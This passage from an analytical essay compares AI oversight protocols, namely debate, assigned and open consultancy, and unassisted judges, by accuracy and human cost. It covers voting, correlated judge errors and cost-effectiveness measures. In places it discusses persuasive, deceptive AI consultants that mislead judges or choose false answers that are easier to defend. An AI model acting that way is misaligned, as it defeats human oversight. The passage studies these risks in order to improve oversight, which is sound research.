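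The follow-up did not test judges with the story alone, because the first study had already shown that quotations help. Its baseline therefore includes expert labour, since someone had to read the story and pick quotations for both answers. The follow-up shows that adding arguments to the quotations has no measurable benefit, but it can't show whether judges given both do better than a judge reading unaided for five minutes.

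Quotations may matter more than arguments even when the judge cannot see the story. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, judges did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Any debate experiment that uses quotations should therefore include a quotations-only baseline, which would take less of the judge's time and require much less writing.

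### Why arguments cost reading time

When a judge has both the source and the experts' material, a fixed limit T has to cover both:

T = t_experts + t_source

When the judge's time is fixed, reading arguments leaves less time for reading the story. Adding arguments therefore raises accuracy only if the judge learns more per second from them than from the reading they displace.

In the single-turn study, two arguments of the maximum length together contained about 1,000 characters. At 240 words per minute, they would take about 44 seconds to read, or about half of the 90-second limit. Yet the median judge who had arguments took only three seconds longer than the median judge who had quotations alone. Either judges skimmed the arguments or they read less of everything else.

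The same tension existed at five minutes. By the pilot medians, judges spent a little over two minutes on the experts' material and a little under two minutes on the story. A judge who read straight through for five uninterrupted minutes would cover about 1,200 words, or a quarter of a 5,000-word story. A judge who searched for the relevant scene could do better.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge could not read the story, so reading arguments took no time away from anything useful. This makes arguments look better than they would if the judge could read it.

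### The reply from Michael and colleagues

Michael and colleagues say their result was positive and the earlier ones were null because the earlier debates were short, the judges could not ask questions, and letting judges look at the story left too small a gap in knowledge between them and the experts.

An experiment that gives every judge the same total time could test much of this. It could test length by comparing one, two and four rounds of debate within the same 20 minutes. The two-turn study is only slight evidence against the length explanation, because it added just one round. The experiment could also test the effect of questions by letting half the judges question the debaters while the other half read a finished transcript for just as long. Questions made no difference with Khan and colleagues' model debaters, but human debaters may respond to them differently.

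The knowledge gap is the most interesting part to test. An experiment could give every judge 20 minutes and use sources of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 words. At 240 words per minute, a judge could read 96% of the shortest source, 24% of the middle one and 5% of the longest. One group would spend the 20 minutes reading or searching the source, another would spend them on a debate without access to the source, and a third could divide the time between the two as it liked. Debate should do relatively better as the source gets longer, and a project could use it for sources above the length at which it overtakes reading.

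Such an experiment would only cover gaps in what people have read. It could not show whether judges can follow arguments from a system that reasons much better than they do, because extra time with a story doesn't improve their reasoning ability.

### Model judges that answer directly

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap in 2024, with models as judges. They used nine sets of questions and four judge models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

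On questions about a text, all four judges, even Gemma 7B, did best when they had the text and answered directly. Without the text, all but Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone.

Debate helped much less on mathematics, science and logic questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly, no hidden text |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
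| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

The two judges of middling strength are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped these two judges a little or not at all. The team suspects that developers had trained the models far more to answer questions than to judge debates. If so, some training as a judge might have changed the result.

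The comparison also did not equalize effort. The unassisted judges answered outright, while the debate judges had up to 900 words of argument to consider. An equal-effort version would let the unassisted judge write as many tokens of reasoning as the debate used. Elasky and colleagues' newer tests, which also hid nothing from the judge, had similarly mixed results.

### The case for open consultancy

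Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because its expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead, even when the model might be trying to deceive them.

Roger's version trains the expert. The expert picks an answer and justifies it, a less expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the expert's reward. If true answers are easier to defend, an expert that pursues the reward learns to choose them, whatever its other aims. After training, the user accepts the expert's answer without judging it, so human judging time is needed only during training.

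This could even beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge finds arguments for the right answer 55% convincing on average and arguments for the wrong one 45%, but mood, wording and luck shift each rating by 30 points or more. The winner of any single debate is then close to random. An expert who can't predict those shifts does best by defending the right answer every time, because it has the higher average. The example assumes that hearing both sides together doesn't help the judge, which supporters of debate dispute.

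An open consultant can also work out the answer before choosing which one to defend. A debater assigned to defend a mathematical claim has little reason to do a long calculation openly when the result may favour the opponent.

Roger estimated a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on the QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not train their consultants to be convincing.

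### Objections to open consultancy

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of model debaters, objected that judges struggle to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. A clever consultant could make equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. If it is easier to convince the judge of a false answer, a deceptive open consultant can choose that answer every time, while an assigned consultant must still defend the truth on half the questions. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, but thought it unclear when and on which tasks this would start to matter.

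One of the researchers who had used the coin flip replied to Roger's post that this method makes the effect of supervision easier to measure. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90%, so a better protocol can add at most 10 percentage points.

The expert's starting accuracy strongly affects how many judgments an experiment needs. Suppose a protocol helps judges catch one in five of an expert's errors without making them reject any correct answers. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 60% if the expert is right half the time, but only from 90% to 92% if the expert is right 90% of the time. Detecting the first improvement takes roughly 400 judgments per protocol and the second about 3,200, assuming independent judgments, 80% power and a 5% significance level. Experiments that use the coin flip therefore need far fewer judgments, but they address a less practical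 question.

The same researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, so that both protocols can benefit from what the model believes. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison of the two, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions about texts, and judges were more accurate on these questions with open consultancy than with open debate. But when the consultant had chosen wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate.

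The first published version of this comparison understated the accuracy of open consultancy. Correcting this was the main change in the plots that Kenton and colleagues reissued in July 2024, after a comment from Roger led them to check their code for errors. In the same exchange, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. This is a serious limitation if the model is sincerely wrong.

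### Judges who could have just agreed

*Confirmation bias* shows how hard it can be for people to improve on an open consultant. Both of its experiments used two-answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly 75% of them, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

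In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on their own and were right 55% of the time. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them read arguments for both answers before the chat, which resembles a one-round debate.

| First experiment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers, then chat | 73% |
| Accepting the model's answer | 75% |

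People who only chatted did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). Reading both arguments gave no significant overall advantage, though it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Someone who accepted the model's answer immediately would have saved nearly all of that time and scored higher, but would have caught none of the model's errors. A study with an open consultant should therefore report accuracy separately for the questions the consultant gets wrong.

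The second experiment gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw an answer written by GPT-4, and half also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

| Second experiment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, suggestions and web research | 73% |
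| Web research with no AI help (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |

The suggestions made no significant difference overall (p = 0.19). In the earlier and larger of two recruitment waves, people who received them did slightly worse. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong judged that only 39% of the suggestions would have steered a non-expert towards the right answer.

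The 106 freelancers did an estimated 1,700 hours of research for an estimated $89,000 or more in pay. As a group, they did no better than someone who accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

The test of people working without AI is worth repeating with more than ten participants. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main groups, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied so much that the group's 73% average has a calculated margin of error of nearly nine points either way.

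Neither experiment tested a full debate. *Confirmation bias* reported that, at the time, there was no known public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues found gains over open consultancy, but their judges were models.

### Choosing the baseline

The unassisted judge should get whatever the judge would have if nobody ran the protocol. That means the same time, source access and search tools, and the model's answer if it would be available anyway.

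| Real setting | What the judge could do without the protocol | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A contract or report that takes 20 minutes to read | Read it | Source visible, with as much time as the protocol takes |
| A million-token record of a coding agent's work | Search it and read parts of it | Source and search tools, with the same time limit |
| Data that the judge may not see | Make an informed guess | Source hidden |
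| A specialist question with public literature | Look things up | Web research for the same time |
| A model that has already given an answer | Accept it or check it | Open consultancy, plus the score from accepting every answer |

Several rows can apply at once. For example, a manager reviewing a coding agent's work has both the record and the agent's claim that the job is done, so the baseline should include both.

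The judge-time account gives the unassisted judge the minutes a judge would spend on the debate, and the full-labour account adds the debaters' hours. For one of Michael and colleagues' human debates, the full-labour total would be about two hours, enough for a single judge to read the story several times.

Assigned consultancy is still useful for finding out how badly a persuasive, dishonest adviser can mislead a judge, but it is a poor baseline for deciding whether to use debate, unless the only alternative is an adviser who is wrong half the time.

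## Spending spare hours on more judges

Every comparison so far has given each question a single judge. If a protocol saves time, a project could use the spare hours to have several judges decide the same question and take a vote.

Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p, and one judge's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right with probability

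p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Protocol | One judge | Majority of three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert, story hidden | 60% | 65% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 83% |
| Model consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Human debate | 84% | 93% |
| Model debate | 88% | 96% |

If judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges using human consultants comes within a percentage point of the accuracy of one judge watching a human debate, and three using model consultants match one judge watching a model debate. Voting only helps when judges are right more than half the time. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35% of the time.

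Adding a second judge does not raise accuracy if a coin toss settles disagreements, since p² + p(1 − p) = p, where p is each judge's accuracy. But a project can start with two judges and call a third only when they disagree. This gives the same verdicts as always using three, and takes 2 + 2p(1 − p) judges per question on average. At 74% accuracy that is about 2.4 judges, about 20% fewer than always using three.

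### What three judges cost

Judgments in the trials by Khan and colleagues took about 9.3 minutes each. If debates and consultancies took equally long, three consultancies would need 28 minutes of judging to reach the same calculated 88% accuracy as one debate, which would need 9.3. Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree reduces the 28 minutes to 22. Consultancy with voting would then match debate on judge time only if each consultancy took less than about 43% as long as a debate. Nothing published suggests a gap that large, and in the trial by Rahman and colleagues both protocols took about 11 minutes.

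Voting takes even more human time with human consultants if each judge needs a new consultation. The next table uses the earlier estimates of labour in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, with 20 minutes for each judge. All the minutes in the table, and the accuracies with three judges, are calculated rather than measured.

| Arrangement | Judge-minutes | Expert-minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
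| One debate | 20 | 100 | 84% |
| One consultancy | 20 | 60–105 | 74% |
| Three judges, one consultancy transcript | 60 | 60–105 | 80% |
| Three judges, a new consultancy each | 60 | 180–315 | 83% |

Three new consultancies take 4 to 6¼ person-hours, two to three times as much as the debate they nearly match in accuracy. Having one consultant read the story once and then talk to all three judges would save roughly 30 to 60 minutes. Sharing a transcript takes much less time, but it lowers accuracy for a reason the formula leaves out.

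### Judges who fail together

Under assigned consultancy, a judge's chance of being right depends heavily on which answer the coin flip gives the consultant to defend. Judges in the human experiment were right 74% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. If half the consultants defended the wrong answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. When three judges share one consultant, a majority vote raises accuracy from 88% to 96% if the consultant defends the right answer, but only from 60% to 65% if not, for an average of 80%. When each judge gets a new consultant and a new coin flip, an unlucky flip affects only one vote, and the majority is right 83% of the time. A project could also make sure that each answer has at least one defender among the three consultants, which raises the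 calculated accuracy to 84%.

Even the 80% assumes that people reading the same transcript make independent mistakes, which is unlikely. If the honest debater leaves out the passage that settles the question, no reader of that debate sees it. Khan and colleagues found that a judge misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence contributed to 25% of wrong debate verdicts, but poor quotations by the honest side contributed to far more. More readers of the same transcript would help with the judges' mistakes but do little about the poor quotations. A new transcript gives the debater another chance to find the right passage, although the same model may overlook it again.

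*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, includes a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the voted error is proportional to

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, three judges reduce the variance to a third. With ρ = 0.5 they reduce it only to two thirds, so three judges are worth about one and a half independent ones. With ρ = 1 the extra judges add nothing.

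The models in that test were close to the last case. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55% of the time. Three independent judges, each as accurate as that single model, would be right 97% of the time by calculation. The jury took three times as many model calls as the single model and gained 0.06 percentage points.

Judges can also share a mistake before they hear any argument. The HARD reading questions are an extreme case, because most of the hurried readers got each of them wrong. Adding more such readers would tend to confirm the error. The same problem limits what a project can learn by polling judges who see neither the story nor an expert. Their guesses take little time to collect, but they probably find the same wrong answer tempting.

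The make-up of a panel can therefore matter more than its size. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, model judges who started with well-grounded views were right about 91% of the time before a debate, and those who started with mistaken views about 13%. If their errors are otherwise independent, a panel of three votes correctly 86% of the time with one mistaken judge and 23% of the time with two. In a real project, nobody would know which judges were mistaken, but recruiting people with different backgrounds makes it less likely that all three share a misconception.

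### Pooled human judgments

Khan and colleagues are the best source on how voting works in practice, because between four and eight people judged each of their 47 test questions under each protocol. Every judge saw a new transcript, and in consultancy the software also drew the consultant's answer again for each judge. The team then calculated how accurate the verdicts would have been with different numbers of votes, averaging over all possible groups of judges.

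They combined judges' answers by simple majority, by taking the most confident judge's answer, and by two votes weighted by confidence. The weighted votes did best, raising debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With only 47 questions, each question is worth about two percentage points, so 95% and 98% differ by only one or two questions.

Pooling judges' answers raised accuracy under every protocol, by up to 10%, and debate stayed ahead. A gain of 10 points would put pooled consultancy at about 88%, the accuracy of debate with one judge. If a coin toss settled ties, a simple majority of six independent judges should in theory reach 93% in consultancy and 99% in debate. Pooled debate came fairly close to 99%, while pooled consultancy fell at least four or five points short of 93%.

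One plausible reason is that dishonest consultants mislead different judges in the same way. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. A second judge facing another dishonest consultant on the same question would also have to draw out that evidence. In a debate, the opposing debater can present it without being asked.

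Six votes take a calculated 56 minutes of judging and cost $33 per question at the team's pay rate. That is a lot for a ten-point gain, and a judge who is allowed to see the source could read one of these stories twice in that time. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain comes from cancelling out judges' lapses or from averaging over better and worse debates. Several judges reading one static transcript could correct for lapses, but averaging over uneven debates requires new ones, which adds to the cost. Giving half the panels a shared transcript and the other half separate transcripts would settle the question.

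Repeated votes by one model judge are a weaker version of the same idea, since they reuse both the transcript and the judge. In debate, three votes raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 points and cut its errors by 19%. Those figures imply a starting accuracy of about 79%, from which three independent judges would have gained nearly 10 points. More than three votes brought no further improvement, and voting did not help at all in consultancy. Repeated voting mostly returns the answer the model already tends to give for a transcript, and in consultancy that answer was wrong almost as often as right.

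### When crowdworkers argue instead of voting

Researchers who buy labels from crowdworkers have directly tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes or on argument among workers. The workers are equals who can all see the source, so these studies test argument as a way to combine opinions, not as a way to supervise a better-informed expert.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were strict and sometimes surprising. For instance, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but being born in a city did not.

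In the voting version, 68 workers only gave answers. The argument version had 37 workers, and the first person to choose each answer wrote a reason for it. Anyone who later chose the opposite answer saw that reason and could switch. Each answer, reason or reconsideration cost 5 cents. The team then simulated different budgets by drawing workers in random order 1,000 times.

| Method | Budget per question | Accuracy | Cost per correct label (calculated) |
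|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, no argument | $0.05 | 58% | $0.09 |
| Eight workers, weighted vote | $0.40 | 64% | $0.63 |
| Argument, selected workers | $0.40 | 77% | $0.52 |
| Argument, selected workers | $1.20 | 84% | $1.43 |

The last row assumes that reaching 84% took the full $1.20. The weighted vote used a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from their answers to all the questions. A simple majority did worse and stayed at 58%. Voting stopped improving after three or four workers, because most of the crowd was wrong about the same sentences.

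Argument clearly beats voting at 40 cents, but several features of the study favour it. The team chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, where voting is weakest. The correct answer to all 20 was "true", so anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have looked like better judgment. The winning version also kept only workers who had written complex reasons during training. Without that filter, argument did no better than voting at 30 cents. The budget leaves out bonuses, training and the pay of workers who failed the filter.

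Some of the benefit may not require an exchange of arguments. In a separate experiment, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time. Those who also had to write reasons were right 66% of the time before they saw anyone else's argument, and 71% afterwards. More than half the gain therefore came before workers saw each other's arguments, although Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra writing drove away weaker workers. A project that prefers voting could ask each voter for a written reason and test whether this is worth the extra time.

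*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) used the same 20 sentences plus three more, and let workers who disagreed talk to each other in a live chat. Chatting raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 points for reading one prewritten counter-argument (p = 0.014).

Each chat took an average of 225 seconds and paid a worker 50 cents, while reconsidering an answer after reading a prewritten argument took 14 seconds and paid 5 cents. Workers averaged about one chat or 0.7 reconsiderations per question. Each additional correct answer therefore works out to about $3.00 with chats and $0.54 with prewritten arguments, excluding pay for workers' first answers and reasons. But the cheaper method stopped improving as the budget grew. After combining all the workers' answers, Chen and colleagues found chats 5 points more accurate than prewritten arguments, even allowing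 for the higher cost. They think much of that cost came from workers waiting for each other, which a version without live chat would avoid.

They recommend saving argument for the hardest questions and for high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they suggest that collecting more labels, even if each is less reliable, may be a better use of resources. That advice makes sense when the errors are scattered, because a model trained on many examples can average them out. It is riskier when judges repeatedly make the same mistake, since the model will learn it.

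Some disagreements have no correct resolution for either method to find. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that earlier studies of argument among workers assumed every disagreement had one. When a question's official answer is doubtful, adding judges will only produce a more precise estimate of opinion.

### More judges only for doubtful cases

A project can save judge time by adding judges only where the first judge is unsure. When Khan and colleagues set aside static-debate judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges got 94% of them right. If static debate was 88% accurate overall, these figures imply that judges were right in 77% of the cases set aside.

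Suppose two more judges review the doubtful cases, each reading a new transcript, and the majority decides. Each question then takes 1.7 judges on average, or about 16 minutes.

| Arrangement | Judges per question | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 88% |
| Two more judges for doubtful cases | 1.7 | 91–94% |
| Third judge only if the first two disagree | 2.2 | 96% |
| Three judges for every question | 3 | 96% |

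The lower figure of 91% applies if the new judges find the doubtful questions as hard as the first judge did. The 94% applies if the first judge was unsure because of an unlucky transcript, so the new judges do as well as usual. Both 96% figures are probably too high, because they were calculated as if errors were independent and all questions were equally hard.

Relying on confidence leaves some errors unreviewed, because confident judges were wrong in 6% of the cases they kept, or about 4% of all questions. Starting with two judges catches some of these errors, because the second may disagree with a confident first judge.

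The method also depends on judges knowing when they are unsure. Human judges in these debates were, if anything, underconfident, and their confidence was a better guide in debate than in consultancy. Model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, but was over 98% confident both times. With a model judge, it may work better to ask twice with the answers swapped and send a person the cases where the verdicts differ. With either kind of judge, a project should choose its cut-off on separate questions with known answers, because 75% may not suit other projects.

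Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a related problem, in which people's answers correct an AI's estimates of survey averages. In their ideal allocation, the number of human labels a task gets is proportional to

√(w × A / c)

where w is the task's importance, A is the variance left after making the best use of the AI's prediction, and c is the price of a label. In their survey of 68 questions, A was ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest. At equal importance and price, the hardest should therefore get about 3.2 times as many labels.

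Because A is unknown in advance, their method estimates it as the labels come in. It matched the error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only up to 4.5% in the real survey. The saving was largest when tasks differed widely in importance, difficulty and price, so a project with fairly uniform questions may do almost as well by spreading its judges evenly.

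## Combining accuracy and cost

Accuracy divided by hours is a poor measure for comparing protocols because a coin flip scores higher than any real protocol. A coin flip takes no time and is right on half of all two-answer questions, so its accuracy per hour is unbounded.

Dividing cost by accuracy has the same flaw. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) rates language models by C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and R is the chance that the attempt is correct. A model needs 1/R independent attempts on average to get its first correct answer, so C/R is the expected cost of a correct answer. This works when someone can recognise a correct answer and stop paying for attempts, but in oversight, recognising the correct answer is the judge's whole task. A free guess would also get the best possible score, because its cost per correct answer would be zero.

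### Gain per hour, incremental cost and net benefit

Let a be a protocol's accuracy, c its cost per question and V the value of a correct answer. The baseline has accuracy a₀ and cost c₀.

- Gain per hour = (a − a₀) / (c − c₀), with costs in hours
- Incremental cost per extra correct answer = (c₂ − c₁) / (a₂ − a₁), where protocol 2 is the next dearer one after protocol 1
- Net benefit = V × a − c

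Health economists use incremental cost and net benefit to compare treatments, with extra years of life in place of correct answers. Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, give the example of a treatment that costs $7,980 more than usual care and adds about eight days of life. Dividing the extra cost by the extra life gives an incremental cost of roughly $348,000 per year of life. If a health system values a year at $350,000, the eight days are worth about $8,025, so the treatment's extra net benefit is $45.

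In the invented example from the start, the judge was right 90% of the time after a 24-minute debate and 75% of the time after a 12-minute consultancy. Suppose the judge could also work alone, searching the source for six minutes, and be right 60% of the time. The next table counts only the judge's time, at $30 an hour, and uses a coin flip as the baseline.

| Protocol | Cost | Accuracy | Correct answers per hour | Gain per hour | Incremental cost | Net benefit if V = $50 |
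|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | $0 | 50% | Unbounded | – | – | $25.00 |
| Six-minute search | $3 | 60% | 6.00 | 1.00 | $30 | $27.00 |
| Consultancy | $6 | 75% | 3.75 | 1.25 | $20 | $31.50 |
| Debate | $12 | 90% | 2.25 | 1.00 | $40 | $33.00 |

Leaving out the coin flip, the search has the most correct answers per hour, consultancy has the largest gain per hour, and debate has the largest net benefit at V = $50. The incremental cost of moving from consultancy to debate is $40 per extra correct answer, so the choice between them depends on V. Debate is worth the extra cost at V = $50 but not at V = $30, where consultancy has a net benefit of $16.50 and debate $15.

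Gain per hour is the right measure when the judge has more questions than they can get through. Suppose the judge has eight hours for 60 questions and guesses on any left when time runs out. Using consultancy on 40 questions and guessing on the other 20 gives 40 correct answers on average, while using debate on 20 and guessing on the other 40 gives 38. If there are only 20 questions, debate gives 18 correct answers on average and consultancy gives 15, and the four hours that consultancy saves help only if the judge has other work.

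Net benefit covers both situations, but someone has to choose V. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, argues that health agencies don't need the incremental ratio because net benefit can replace it. The ratio is still useful in a published study because readers can compare it with their own V. A study can also report net benefit at several values of V. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, recommends doing this at £25,000 and £35,000 per year of life in full health when a comparison involves several treatments or small differences.

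### Dominated protocols and mixtures

A protocol is dominated if another one is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses this definition for AI systems and calls the set of options that are not dominated the Pareto frontier. Someone who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to choose a dominated protocol, whatever value they put on a correct answer.

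Every more accurate option costs more than the six-minute search, so the search is not dominated. But a judge who used consultancy on half the questions and flipped a coin on the rest would also spend an average of six minutes per question, and would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the search. Health economists call an option like the search extendedly dominated, and NICE requires analysts to remove such options before calculating the incremental ratios. Without the search, consultancy is compared with the coin flip and costs $24 per extra correct answer, up from $20 when it was compared with the search. The coin flip is the best choice if a correct answer is worth less than $24, consultancy from $24 to $40, and debate above $40.

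*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on accuracy and cost, uses the same idea. It joins the best agents with straight lines because a user can choose between two agents at random, such as one for 30% of tasks and the other for 70%. Mixing can also use up a fixed budget exactly. With eight hours and 30 questions, the judge could hold 10 debates and 20 consultancies and get 24 answers right, compared with 22.5 from 30 consultancies and 23 from 20 debates and 10 guesses.

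Mixing doesn't help someone who needs every answer to be at least 85% reliable, because the questions sent to consultancy would still fall short. They would do better to set the minimum accuracy first and then look for the protocol that meets it with the least human time and model effort.

### Why one budget is not enough

Most protocols can run at several costs, because an experimenter can change the number of rounds, the word limit, the number of drafts or the number of judges. Each setting gives another point on a curve of accuracy against cost. The figures below are invented.

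| Judge-minutes per question | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 72% | 74% | 62% |
| 20 | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| 40 | 76% | 86% | 96% |

Debate is the most accurate method at 20 minutes, but consultancy is more accurate than debate at five minutes, and reading is more accurate than debate at 40. An experiment that tested only the 20-minute versions would miss this. The curve also shows when more time on a question adds little. Doubling a debate from 20 minutes to 40 adds two percentage points, while using the extra 20 minutes to debate a second question instead of guessing adds 34 points on that question.

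Michael and colleagues did not assign different budgets, but their data could give a rough curve of accuracy against budget because judges stated a probability after every round. A researcher could calculate how accurate the judges would have been if all of them had stopped after one round, after two, and so on, keeping the final answer of any judge who had already stopped. Comparing debates that ended early with ones that ran long would be misleading, since judges tend to continue when they are unsure. The weakness of the round-by-round method is that judges who know they can continue may not think as hard about their early probabilities.

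The curve can also change with the unit of cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. The most expensive model run was on the frontier in just one of nine benchmarks. A study of human debate would ideally plot accuracy against judge-hours and person-hours separately, since a protocol can be on one frontier but not the other.

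When many settings are tested, the highest score will be partly due to luck. If ten settings are all truly 75% accurate and each is tested on 100 separate questions, the highest score will average about 82%. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing the cheapest policy on one set of cases, freezing it, and checking on new cases whether it meets the reliability target.

### The judge's score

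Michael and colleagues scored their judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds, so the score combines accuracy with length. Before the penalty for extra rounds, certainty in the right answer scores 0 and a probability of 1% scores about −6.6. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the beginning and stops there scores −1.

| Setting | Average score | Average rounds | Score without the penalty (calculated) |
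|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | 2.7 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | −1.16 | 4.2 | −0.95 |
| AI debate | −1.20 | 3.8 | −1.01 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | 4.0 | −1.04 |

The calculated column assumes that judges paid for every round. If the first round was free, each figure in it would be 0.05 lower.

Only human debate scored better than the coin flip. Little of its lead over human consultancy came from the penalty. The difference of 1.3 rounds accounts for 0.065 of the 0.35-point gap, and the rest comes from the probabilities that judges gave.

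Judges were right in 74% of human consultancies but scored no better than a coin flip even without the penalty, because confident mistakes sharply lower a logarithmic score. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always states 74% confidence would average −0.83 before the penalty. One who is right just as often but always claims 95% would average −1.18. Judges were overconfident in human consultancy, while in human debate they were overconfident only when they were more than 90% sure.

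This matters to a project that uses the probabilities, perhaps to decide which questions need a second judge. But if a project uses only the verdicts, 74% accuracy is still much better than 50%, and the score makes consultancy look worse than it was.

The penalty is a crude measure of cost. It leaves out expert labour, so a round with two debaters carries the same penalty as a round with one consultant. It also ignores time, so a judge loses 0.05 whether a round takes two minutes or twenty. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 after pilots, based on its effect on a judge's decision to continue, not the price of anyone's time.

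The amount of time that a gain in accuracy is worth depends heavily on whose time we count. If a judge spends 20 minutes on a debate of 2.7 rounds, as assumed earlier, then under a penalty of 0.05 per round, going from a coin flip to certainty is worth about 2.5 hours of judging. If we count the estimated two person-hours that everyone spends on the debate, it is worth about 15 person-hours. By our calculation, human debate would have scored no better than a coin flip with a penalty of about 0.09 per round, although judges facing a higher penalty would probably have stopped sooner.

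### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but approving a false answer often does more damage than rejecting a true one. Let L_A be the loss from accepting a false answer and L_R the loss from rejecting a true one. The expected loss per question, including the cost of the protocol, is

L_A × P(false and accepted) + L_R × P(true and rejected) + c

where P is the share of all questions that end that way. The best protocol has the lowest total.

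This can considerably widen the gap between debate and assigned consultancy. By the earlier figures, judges in the human consultancies erred in 40% of the cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer and in about 12% of the others, which gives 20 false acceptances and 6 false rejections per 100 questions. Human debate had 16 errors per 100. If someone used it to check proposed answers, half of them right, and the errors split evenly, there would be 8 of each kind.

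| Loss from a false acceptance, with a false rejection costing 1 | Consultancy, total loss per 100 questions | Debate, total loss per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 16 |
| 5 | 106 | 48 |
| 20 | 406 | 168 |

These totals are calculated and exclude the human hours and model effort that the protocols use. When both errors count equally, debate reduces the loss by 10 units per 100 questions. When a false acceptance counts five times as much as the other error, debate reduces it by 58 units.

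Elasky and colleagues think false acceptances are the worse error when verdicts serve as training rewards. Rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. With the larger Qwen pairing, full debate cost 2.4 cents more per task than consultancy. It produced 7 to 10 fewer false acceptances per 100 verdicts, as reported earlier, which works out to an extra 24 to 33 cents for each one avoided.

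False rejections must also count as a loss, though, or the best judge would be one that rejected everything. Judges also err in different directions. When they saw only the answer, the Qwen and Gemini judges in the three pairings where debate helped approved too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. A study should therefore publish both error rates for each judge, so that readers can weight each kind of error by how much it matters to them.

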